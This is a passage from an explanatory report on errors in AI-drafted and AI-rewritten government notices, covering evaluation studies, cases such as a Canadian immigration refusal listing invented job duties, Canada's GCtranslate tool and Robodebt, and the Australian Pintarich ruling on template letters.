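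| Changed duty | You must tell us if your income changes. | You should tell us if your income changes. |
| Changed date or amount | Appeal within 30 days of the date on this letter. | Appeal within 30 days of receiving this letter. |
| Over-general statement | Students with children can claim. | Students can claim. |
| Added reassurance | We are reviewing your claim. | We are reviewing your claim, so you do not need to do anything. |
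| Legal term replaced by an everyday word | You can appeal against this decision. | You can complain about this decision. |

These errors overlap, since a dropped condition often leaves an over-general statement, and added reassurance is usually an invented fact. They are worth separating because they tend to have different causes. For example, conditions disappear when a model shortens a text, while reassurance often comes from an instruction about tone.

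Developers already try to prevent some rewriting errors. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025), on rewriting Spanish in plain language, includes a prompt that tells the model to keep names and dates and not to turn "2000" people into "many people". The prompt doesn't show how often the model would make these errors without the instruction.

Replaced legal terms are harder to prevent, because simplifying a text means finding simpler words. Under a Catalan rule quoted in *SimpCue* (2026), a document arriving on a *dia inhàbil* counts as received on the next *dia hàbil*. The easy version uses *dia laborable*, the everyday term for a working day. Spanish administrative law does not count Saturday as a *dia hàbil*, but many people work on Saturdays, so a reader could get the date wrong. The Dutch letter in which *besluit* (decision) became *antwoord* (response) had the same kind of error.

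### Why the source text matters

An agency can ask a model to reword an approved letter, answer a question using a law the agency supplies, or answer a question with no source text. Without a source, the model has to answer from memory and may state a rule that has since changed. It can also omit or distort part of the text even when it is given the right one. An error rate measured on one of these tasks therefore should not be used for another.

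In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts criticised missing or wrong statutes in 11 of the 32 answers they commented on when models had only sample answers as a guide. When the models also received the relevant statutes, the experts did so in 6 of 36. Criticism that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The numbers are small, but they suggest that supplying the law prevents some errors in citing statutes and does much less to prevent errors in applying them. A letter about one person's case needs to use the right rule and apply it correctly.

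### Rewriting a supplied text

Rewriting is the most likely use of a model for notices, but there is little evidence about the errors models make when they do it. Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues had 11 models rewrite ten documents from a Brazilian federal university (*Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM*). The university calls these documents public notices, but they announce things like scholarships and competitions to students in general, so they are not official notices in the sense used here.

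Holanda and colleagues read every output and counted documents with gross failures, which were unintelligible text, a repetition of the prompt, or more than three paragraphs in English. They found 12 among the 110 documents, 7 of them from one small model, Phi-3. Seven of the models, including both versions of Gemini, had none. The researchers call these failures hallucinations, a word that usually means false statements, but they did not count false statements. Texts from the models with no failures could therefore still have contained errors.

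Phi-4, for example, also had no gross failures. Five readers then compared two of its simplified documents with the originals. One found a sentence with wrong information in the second document. Another, who always reads such notices and often helps write them, saw no difference between that document and its original.

The readability formulas didn't identify the faulty documents either. Phi-3 had the best average of any model on one formula, at 76.85 out of 100 compared with 51.54 for the originals, even though seven of its ten documents were faulty.

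The method may also have caused some errors. The software split each document into pieces of up to 4,000 characters and gave them to the models separately. If a rule fell in one piece and its exception in the next, the model would have rewritten the rule without the exception.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) reanalysed the most detailed ratings of legal faithfulness, which cover 297 French-language insurance clauses simplified by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students had scored how well each simplified clause kept the legal meaning, starting from ten and taking off a point for each error. The most common error was omission. The amount by which a clause was shortened predicted the students' scores better than any of the software measures of similarity in meaning.

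The students disagreed widely. Three of them gave an average score of 7.61, which corresponds to between two and three errors per clause, and the other two gave 4.34, which corresponds to between five and six. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Even people with legal training may disagree about how many errors a simplified text contains, so an error rate depends heavily on who counts them.

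Some developers avoid rewriting for this reason. In *Comparative Evaluation of Transformer-Based Models for Plain Language Classification*, Üveges (2026) tested models that only marked sentences in Hungarian tax administration texts as plain or not plain, so that a writer could revise the difficult ones. The best model scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed sentences against false alarms. This score is modest, but a wrong mark doesn't change the legal content.

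### Drafting from a case file

In the Colorado unemployment trial, the model drafted questions from a case file instead of rewriting an approved text or answering from memory. Magesh and colleagues collected 788 questionnaires from eight officials, who worked on 200 old claims with or without the model. The officials used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time. Reviewers who did not know how each version was produced strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones.

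The 22% doesn't mean that the other drafts were false, because officials mostly edited them to focus on what mattered for the decision. The trial measured preferences, time and editing, but did not count invented facts. Even a question can contain an invented fact. "Why did you leave without telling your manager?" is a drafting error if nothing in the file shows that the worker did so. The officials had no backlog during the trial, and they might check drafts less carefully on a busy day.

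### Answering from a supplied text

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models for use in the German public sector. An agency could run most of them on its own computers. In one task, the models answered questions about a supplied text. The part of this task closest to official advice has 129 questions about three laws, taken from German ministries' web pages. Each model received the full text of the law, about 5,500 words on average, and had to answer in at most five sentences that citizens could understand.

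Another model, GPT-4o mini, then split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the source text supported them. Across all 39 models, the average share of supported claims was 0.76 for both short Wikipedia passages and short extracts from public documents, but 0.54 for the laws. Individual models' averages over the three sets ranged from 0.20 to 0.83.

The share of false claims is probably lower than the average of 0.54 suggests. Taken literally, that score means that the law did not support almost half of the claims. Dalerci and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini compared wording too strictly and marked down correct paraphrases, and answers for citizens have to paraphrase the law. The average also includes some very small models that few agencies would choose.

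The score can also be too high because it covers only what an answer contains. For example, if the law requires people to repay an overpayment unless the agency caused it, the answer "You must repay the overpayment" could count as supported even though it omits the exception that matters most to some readers. MÖVE's score is therefore narrower than full faithfulness, which also covers omissions.

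The same project tested summaries of EU laws, Swiss court rulings and ministry publications. The best model scored 0.780. This score averages two measures of similarity to a reference summary, a measure of factual agreement with it, and the share of summaries that were in German, so it is not an error rate. The rankings varied by type of text. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two sets and 27th on the Swiss rulings, so an agency can't assume that a model that summarises reports well will also summarise court rulings well.

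Software can also search for its own source text. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, using an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Five experts reviewed 449 answers. When the system searched the open web, the experts objected to at least one source in 65 of 187 answers (35%), usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. When it searched only the service's own articles, they objected much less often, and only to outdated articles from 2011 to 2013.

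An agency that stores its approved paragraphs in such a collection would have the same problem whenever a benefit rate changed. A model could copy the old figure exactly, so checking its text against the source would reveal no error.

### Answering from memory

The largest test of AI answers about public services comes from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a model write a set of 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. The model imitated the way people ask for advice online. They then put the questions to 11 models without giving them the web pages.

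To score an answer, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into claims and checks each one against the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two shares:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, with a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has ten facts, one of them an appeal deadline. A model makes ten claims and gets only the deadline wrong. Its precision, recall and score are all 0.9. Nine of the 11 models had a median score of 0.92 or more, so an answer that could make someone miss their appeal would score only slightly below average. The formula gives every fact the same weight, but a few operative elements of a notice matter far more than the rest.

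| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

The means are lower than the medians because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. The models almost never declined to answer. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.67% of ordinary answers, and only Kimi K2 had a measured refusal rate clearly above that.

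A mean of 0.87 does not show that 13% of claims were false, because correct claims also count against the model if they are missing from the expected answer or newer than the web page. But the scoring may also have been too lenient. If an expected answer had ten facts, Claude would have made about 27 claims, and about 20 of them would have to match those ten facts for it to score 0.87. Some of its claims probably repeated one another, but the small scoring model may also have accepted claims it should have rejected. The researchers checked 100 scoring outputs by hand and found only minor disagreements.

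Shorter answers were not more accurate. When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three sample answers, six models made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower than before, which the researchers did not expect. This suggests that agencies can't count on a shorter letter to contain fewer mistakes.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam. Models that answered correctly more often were not necessarily better at indicating when they could not answer. City staff also struggled to see what a benchmark score meant for their own work, such as drafting letters to residents.

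The MÖVE and CitizenQuery scores both run from 0 to 1, but they aren't directly comparable because one model had the text of the law and the other did not. The MÖVE score also ignores omissions, and its scoring model was too strict, while CitizenQuery's may have been too lenient. The 0.54 for answers based on full laws therefore doesn't mean that models do worse with a source text than without one.

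### Errors in sentences that read well

Changing "must" to "may" alters a sentence's legal effect but leaves it grammatical and fluent, so the error is harder to notice than gibberish or English paragraphs in a Portuguese document. To test whether software can detect such changes, Baral made single edits to sentences from two Quebec laws, on car insurance and road safety. The resulting 373 pairs of sentences shared 93% of their words on average but differed in legal effect.

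Thirteen automatic measures compared each edited sentence with its original. The table shows the average drop in score as a percentage of the gap between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. A drop of 100% would mean that the edited sentence scored the same as an unrelated one.

| Edit | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| "Not" removed | 33% |
| "Before" and "after" swapped | 27% |
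| Amount multiplied by ten | 26% |
| "Must" changed to "may" | 24% |
| "May" changed to "must" | 17% |
| "All" changed to "some" | 15% |
| "And" and "or" swapped | 7% |
| "Insurer" and "insured" swapped | 4% |

The last row is based on only 14 sentences, but the error is serious because readers who believe that the insurer must report an accident might not report it themselves. Scores based on similarity of wording or meaning barely changed with any of the edits.

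A language model asked to judge legal meaning did better, but it still gave the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. It was more lenient when "may" became "must" (8.02) than when "must" became "may" (4.72). In a benefit letter, changing "may" to "must" could make an optional form seem compulsory and discourage people from claiming. Baral planted these errors, so the results measure how well software detects errors, not how often models make them. The edits also followed fixed patterns, and no lawyer rated them.

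Heavier rewriting makes a small change harder to detect. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 scientific texts. Four models judged whether the meaning was the same, sometimes with only that sentence changed and sometimes with the surrounding text rewritten as well. The altered sentence was identical in both cases, but the models wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text was also rewritten. A short checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met all the criteria Kaliutau set in advance, but the effect was in the same direction in all eight.

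Overly general statements cause similar problems. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's marking of Korean legal answers with human marking and found that they agreed 88% of the time. When they differed, the model was usually stricter, but it often accepted generic answers that human markers penalised for not naming the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. A notice that says "Write to the relevant authority" may be accurate, but it doesn't tell readers where to send an appeal.

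People may have the same difficulty, though few studies have tested this directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the written exam for the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals. The examiners rated the style and language of the answers very highly, but found that the answers cited statutes that did not exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. Specialists caught these errors, but the paper warns that such texts could give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness", and most recipients of a notice are non-experts.

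### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Gross failures have largely disappeared in newer and larger models. In the Brazilian study, only fairly small models that can run on a single computer produced them. Einarsson and colleagues also describe false statements and invented references as receding problems, though both still occur.

Progress on subtler errors is less clear. In the CitizenQuery test, the median score rose from 0.927 for ChatGPT 4o to 0.956 for ChatGPT 5.2, so the typical answer improved. The mean rose only from 0.786 to 0.810, which could be chance in a sample of 500 questions. The scores were as spread out as before (a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.32), so some of the newer model's answers were still very poor. Some of these low scores may come from faulty expected answers, since all four ChatGPT versions had almost the same spread.

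In MÖVE, Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, stayed closest to the source text in its answers, ahead of several large models released in 2025. However, the differences among large models were small, and the scoring was too crude to rank them reliably. Much stronger models have appeared since both tests. They probably make fewer mistakes of every kind, but neither test shows how many fewer, or whether dropped conditions have become rarer as quickly as invented facts.

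### Translations and real notices

None of these studies measures errors in translated notices. New Jersey checked one form with Spanish speakers, but that check doesn't give an error rate. Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Einarsson and colleagues note that models still do better in English than in Icelandic on the same task. In the German summary test, one small model wrote only 39.6% of its summaries in German, although the source texts and instructions were in German. Larger models rarely make this mistake, but one wrong word in a translation can still change a duty, as when Spanish *debe* (must) becomes *debería* (should).

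There is also no measured error rate for official notices that a model has written or rewritten. The closest evidence is the Dutch trial of rewritten letters and the Brazilian university documents. Privacy is one obstacle. Colorado required researchers to keep all claims data on its own secure systems, which limited them to models that could run there. Public documents are much easier to study, but they don't contain the personal amounts and dates that make an error in a notice so harmful.

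The studies also don't measure how often officials make the same errors without a model. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in the federal workers' compensation system contain errors, and that 44% of refusals of food aid are incorrect. These figures do not separate bad wording from bad decisions. An agency that found one wrong deadline in every 200 machine-drafted letters would therefore need to check its older letters in the same way to know whether the model had made such errors more common.

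## Reported cases of wrong official text

No error rate is available for real machine-drafted notices, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The best documented is a Canadian refusal letter from February 2026 that described work the applicant had never done.

### A refusal that described the wrong job

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing, is a postdoctoral fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused her permanent residence about a year after she applied because her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting, none of which was in her application.

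The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March 2026, and later accounts draw on its reporting. The most detailed is Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). Its headline wrongly calls Adé Nigerian, though the article later mentions that Adé is from France.

A note at the bottom of the refusal letter disclosed that generative AI had been used to help process the application. According to the Star's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the note also stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

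Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. An officer will look at the application again, but reopening the file does not guarantee approval. The department maintained that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it.

The wrong duties, the AI disclosure and the reopening are well established, but the cause of the error is uncertain. Vukelic said the system "hallucinated my client's job description", and Slashdot's headline presents this as fact, but he also said he would love to see what the officer saw. At least three explanations fit the public evidence.

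| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A model invented the duties while summarising her file | The letter disclosed the use of generative AI | The model's saved output, with no matching text in any document |
| Text from another applicant's file got into hers | The duties fit together as one real trade | The same wording in the other file |
| An officer typed or pasted the wrong text | Offices made such slips long before AI | The letter's editing history |

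Given the disclosure, the most likely explanation is probably that a model invented the duties, but a model could also have copied them accurately from a document that did not belong in the file. If a model wrote the duties, the officer checking the letter either did not compare them with Adé's documents or missed an obvious mismatch. If an officer pasted them in, the officer may have checked every word the model produced, and the mistake was in text the model did not write.

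### Processing and deciding

The department published its first AI strategy in the same month as the refusal. Powell (2026) explains in *When AI gets it wrong* that the strategy rules out AI tools that refuse applications or recommend refusing them, and requires officers to base every refusal on their own review. Powell is a Canadian lawyer who answers readers' questions about immigration. According to Slashdot's summary, the department is also experimenting with generative AI for research, summarising and analysis.

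The department later went further and said that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. This is consistent with the note on Adé's letter only if summarising a file counts as processing the application rather than deciding it.

That distinction means very little in a case like Adé's. The officer had to compare her actual duties with the experience she claimed, and anyone who accepted that she wired control circuits would have had to refuse her claim to have worked as a scientist. A model that supplies the list of duties can therefore determine the result without recommending anything. The test in the American rule on high-impact AI is whether a tool's output is a principal basis for a decision, which is at least the right question about such a summary.

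Officers may also have little time to check. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé applied for permanent residence, where reviews may take longer, so the figure may not apply to her case. Ziaie Moayyed also thinks that once software flags an applicant as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a computer suggests.

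Software helped produce immigration refusals in Canada before generative AI. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that helps officers review information, organise files and prepare reasons in high-volume categories such as study permits. Cassandra Fultz, who works at a Canadian immigration firm, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals whose only stated reason is that the purpose of a visit "is not consistent with a temporary stay". Such refusals don't address the evidence applicants sent in, so applicants cannot tell whether the officer misread it.

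Adé's letter was wrong but specific, so she could see immediately that the duties it described were not hers. An agency worried about embarrassing mistakes could tell a model to keep its reasons general. The letters would then contain fewer visible errors, but people would find it harder to discover that an officer had relied on the wrong facts.

### Why one letter cannot give an error rate

The Canadian case shows that a wrong statement of fact can get past an officer and into a refusal, even when the agency's policy requires a human check, but it does not show how often this happens. For example, an agency might send 10,000 letters with AI-written passages, 100 of which contain a serious false statement. If half of the people affected notice, a fifth of those complain, and one complaint in ten reaches a newspaper, the public hears of one case. The public would also hear of one case if only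 one of the 10,000 letters were wrong and its recipient had a persistent lawyer, although the error rate would be a hundred times lower.

Some errors are also much more likely to become public than others. Adé could recognise a false account of her own job, but she would probably have missed a wrong time limit for going to court. Powell notes that these time limits are short, so by the time someone else noticed the error, it might have been too late to go to court.

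Without the note disclosing the use of AI, the wrong duties would probably have looked like an ordinary clerical mistake, and nobody would have counted the letter as an AI case. Most applicants get no such note. New Canadian Media describes a University of Toronto study that compared the department's own assessment of its visa-sorting software with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. The official documents stressed transparency and human oversight, while the applicants compared bank balances and waiting times to try to work out what had happened to them. An agency that discloses its use of AI will therefore seem to have more AI errors than one that doesn't, even if its letters are better.

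Journalists have found more AI errors in published documents than in private letters. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or references embarrassed governments. Anyone can check whether a cited study exists, but a missing exception in a benefit letter is much harder for outsiders to find, because usually only the recipient and the agency see the letter.

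### Canada's translation tool

Canada's federal government has to serve the public in both English and French. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reports that the government decided to build its own tool while civil servants' use of free translation websites was rising sharply. The government's Translation Bureau launched the tool, GCtranslate, in September 2025. The alternative to GCtranslate was therefore often a free website rather than a professional translator.

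After a pilot in seven departments and agencies, the Canadian government began to introduce its AI translation tool, GCtranslate, across the government on 30 April 2026. Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced in June that the tool had translated over 300 million words. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported that the tool had made a large number of errors in its first six months. Those six months seem to be counted from the wider introduction in April rather than from the original launch.

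Even a low error rate can produce a long and alarming list of errors. At one serious mistake per million words, 300 million words would contain 300 serious mistakes. Whether 300 would be a good result depends on how many mistakes the free websites or hurried human translators would have made in the same texts, and on how many of the 300 reached the public.

The best-known mistranslations in this story did not come from GCtranslate. The Logic described them in May 2025, months before the launch, from a government slide deck. One sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, told English speakers to put their keys and phones "in a bin", which the French version rendered as *poubelle*, a rubbish bin. Another told cyclists to ride in single file, and the French used *fichier*, a file of documents. The Logic points out that people can make such mistakes with a dictionary. Public Services and Procurement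 Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* uses the bin error as an example in staff training.

Each of these mistakes comes from an English word whose two meanings have different words in French. Notices contain many such words. A "charge" on an account is *frais* (a fee), but a charge in court is an *accusation*. A traveller can tell from the tray on the conveyor belt that they are not meant to throw their phone away, but someone who reads about an *accusation* in a letter about an unpaid bill has no such clue and may panic.

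The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal text but requires a professional translator to review translations meant for the public. The staff presentation describes the tool as suitable for informal emails, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings, but warns against relying on it for texts such as news releases, health advisories and contracts. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a message to its employees, also says that the tool may make errors and that careful review remains essential.

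As far as these documents describe it, the software does not enforce this distinction. Staff may use it for material up to Protected B, a security level that covers sensitive personal information, so it can handle most letters about individual cases. Whether a translator sees such a letter before it goes out depends on staff following the rule.

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, which represents about 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists, believes that more and more translation goes through AI without any review (Vachon 2026, in *Fédéral*). Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union, said that departments often expect hundreds of thousands of words in a few days and use the tool as an excuse to accept lower quality. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but those members are also well placed to see what departments send out.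 Its complaint is about government translation in general, so it does not show that any unreviewed notice has reached the public.

The government's evidence that the tool works is not much better. Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, claims that GCtranslate is already improving speed and accuracy. The staff presentation reports that over 90% of users are satisfied. But the users are the employees who put text into the tool, and many of them use it because they could not write the French themselves. They can judge its speed and convenience, but to judge its accuracy the government would need French-speaking readers and a translator to compare the two versions. Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, similarly argues in Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* that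 the number of pages translated does not guarantee effective communication.

### Kingsland's ordinances

The ChatGPT history handed over by the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, shows in unusual detail how machine-drafted text becomes official. The manager, Lee Spell, asked for the data centre ordinance on 23 December 2025, and the city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. ChatGPT had written or edited most of it, including the limits on noise and water use and the rules for testing generators. Before the vote, one council member praised the "really good work" and said they did not know who had put it together.

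An ordinance applies to everyone, and a council votes on it in public. Companies that want to build a data centre will probably have lawyers read it closely. An official notice, such as a letter to one resident, usually gets no such scrutiny. If several elected officials can approve a text without knowing that a chatbot wrote it, a resident is unlikely to find out who or what wrote a letter about a fine.

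An error in the ordinance could still end up in a notice. Suppose ChatGPT had carried over a generator rule that made sense for DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, but not for a city of 20,000 people. An official who quoted the rule correctly in a letter about a breach would repeat the mistake.

Transformer also shows why nobody else may check such a text. Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He said ChatGPT let him hand off routine work and spend more time on construction projects. This helps a small city, but it also means that one person can write the prompt, judge the answer and send the result. Spell used a free account, which usually excludes OpenAI's most advanced models. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer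 that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions.

### Robodebt: false debts without a language model

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, sent misleading letters to hundreds of thousands of people in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It produced them with templates and simple arithmetic, without a language model.

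Software compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported to Centrelink. If the two did not match, Centrelink wrote to ask the person to confirm or correct the yearly figure. If the person confirmed it or did not reply, the software spread the income evenly over the period of employment and used the result to calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost the job, and then claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. If the employer's record showed the job as lasting all year, the software would assign A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person would appear to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. The yearly figure in the letter would be correct, and a recipient who checked it against a payslip would find that it matched.

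Adé could see that her letter was wrong because it contained a false statement about her own life, but Robodebt's first letter asked people about a yearly income figure that was correct. They needed to know that the agency would divide this figure by the number of fortnights unless they supplied the details themselves, and the letter did not make this clear.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the early letters were unclear and left out important information, including the dedicated helpline number and the fact that people could ask for more time or for help from an officer. The department improved the letters but kept averaging incomes until November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The Royal Commission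 that investigated the scheme concluded in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal".

A first letter that explained the averaging would have given some people a reason to send in their payslips, which could have prevented a false debt. But no rewording could have corrected the later demand for money, because the calculation behind it was wrong. If a language model had rewritten that demand in plain English without changing its meaning, the demand would still have been wrong, and it might have persuaded more people to pay.

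Robodebt also suggests that a repeated error can be hard to stop. Because the same method produced every debt, complaints to the Ombudsman, news reports and court cases could all point to a single fault. Yet the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report, mostly for legal and political reasons. If a model makes a different mistake in each letter, there is no common fault to point to, and each recipient has to show separately that something went wrong.

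### Reported successes

New Jersey is the most relevant reported success. Besides translating its unemployment application, the state has used generative AI to make its emails to claimants clearer, and officials have reported that claimants replied faster. This is plausible, since people in the field trials were more likely to act when the layout was simpler and there were fewer questions.

If the state measured the faster replies by comparing emails from before and after the change, a quieter month or a different mix of claimants could explain part of the difference. Sending the old and new versions at random during the same weeks would avoid this problem.

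An average reply time can also improve because some people have stopped replying. In an invented example, 100 people receive the old email. Sixty reply after 5 days, 20 reply after 25 days, and the rest never do, so the average reply time is 10 days. With the new email, 60 still reply after 5 days, but only 10 reply after 25, because the other ten wrongly believe they don't need to. The average falls to just under 8 days, although ten more people have failed to respond and may lose their benefits. An agency should therefore report the share of all recipients who replied correctly by the deadline, as well as the average reply time.

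Even a well-designed comparison of reply times would not show whether the new emails were accurate. If staff edited the model's drafts, as New Jersey did with its translations, the result would also reflect their edits. It would still be useful to another state that plans to edit its drafts just as carefully.

Agencies choose which pilots to publicise, so published successes are as selective a sample as published errors. The Colorado trial is unusual because the researchers also published its disappointing results.

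## What courts and statutes say when a notice is wrong or unclear

When someone relies on an official letter that is wrong, whether the agency or the recipient bears the loss varies by country and depends largely on whether the error is in a promise, a reason, a deadline or a piece of advice. The judgment closest to machine drafting is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerns a template letter that the responsible official had not read before it went out.

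### The tax letter that recorded no decision

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office put his debt at A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who phoned Pintarich in early December.

According to Celantano's note of the call, the office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge", but Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

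Celantano entered some details into a template, and a computer system generated the letter and sent it from another location. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it called a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge (GIC) amount". The sum was about A$17,000 more than the tax and A$318,000 less than the total debt. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter, and he said there were "hundreds of template letters around".

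Pintarich's bank lent him the money based on the letter, and he paid on the last day. Three weeks later, Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the request to waive the interest. The office refused the request in May 2015, admitted in August 2015 that it had issued the letter in error, and waived only part of the interest in May 2016.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that there had been no decision to waive anything, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He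 wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than A$75,000.

The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They thought the situation "quite unusual" and expected that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Such a letter would still be a decision, though not the one the official meant to make. Kerr would have asked whether the official was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, and the request was on his desk. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the payment date in the letter while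 rejecting the rest. He pointed out that the bank, which was not a party to the case, might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

Kerr's view depends partly on Pintarich having had no warning that the letter was wrong. The tax office disagreed, because the statements it sent him in December and January still showed the full debt, with interest growing. But the letter promised to settle the debt only once he had paid, so a full balance before 30 January was consistent with it.

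The ruling is narrower than it may seem because it did not decide whether the letter was a binding contract, or whether the office should be held to its word because Pintarich had relied on it. Nobody argued either point at the trial. The appeal judges raised both at the hearing but refused to consider them because the tax office might have brought different evidence if they had been argued at trial. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). A senior tax official later told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

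### A model in place of the template

Australian courts have long dealt with typing errors and unread letters, but a language model can write a letter containing an entire conclusion that no official has reached. The table applies the reasoning of each side in *Pintarich* to hypothetical letters worded by a model. The outcomes are inferences, not court rulings.

| What happened | Majority's reasoning | Justice Kerr's reasoning |
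|---|---|---|
| The official decides to refuse, but the letter grants the request | No decision to grant, and perhaps no refusal, since nothing has expressed it | Decision to grant |
| Nobody has considered the request, and the letter grants it | No decision | Decision to grant, if the official handling the request had authority |
| Nobody has considered the request, and the letter refuses it | No decision, so the request is still open | Decision to refuse, which the recipient can challenge |
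| The official grants the request on a condition, and the letter omits the condition | Unclear | Decision to grant without the condition |

The majority's reasoning can help a recipient, because a refusal that no official considered would leave the application open. But the recipient usually cannot find out what the official considered. The agency has the files and employs the witness, so it can prove that a favorable letter was a mistake much more easily than the recipient can prove that an unfavorable one was.

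The majority's test also gives agencies a poor incentive, because an agency could more easily disown a model's drafts if its officials sent them unread. If Celantano had read the letter before sending it, the tax office would have found it harder to argue that he had reached no conclusion about the interest.

The judges expected such cases to be rare, but that was doubtful even in 2018. Huggins cites a 2017 news article that counted 29 legal provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on an official's behalf. With templates, a letter can differ from what the official intended only if the wrong template is chosen or the template contains a sentence the official did not expect. An AI model that writes each letter from scratch can introduce a mismatch in any of them.

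Kerr's approach suits machine-drafted letters better, since people can only act on what they receive, but it could be expensive. If an agency used a model to draft its letters and wrongly told 10,000 people that they owed no interest, it would have to honour the letters or find a legal ground for setting them aside. Kerr left room for the second option, noting that the tax office had chosen not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, which an agency can in some circumstances disregard and make again. He also stressed that the law allowed Celantano to waive this interest, so his reasoning is much less help to someone whose letter promises money that the agency cannot legally pay.

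### Notices too confusing to be lawful

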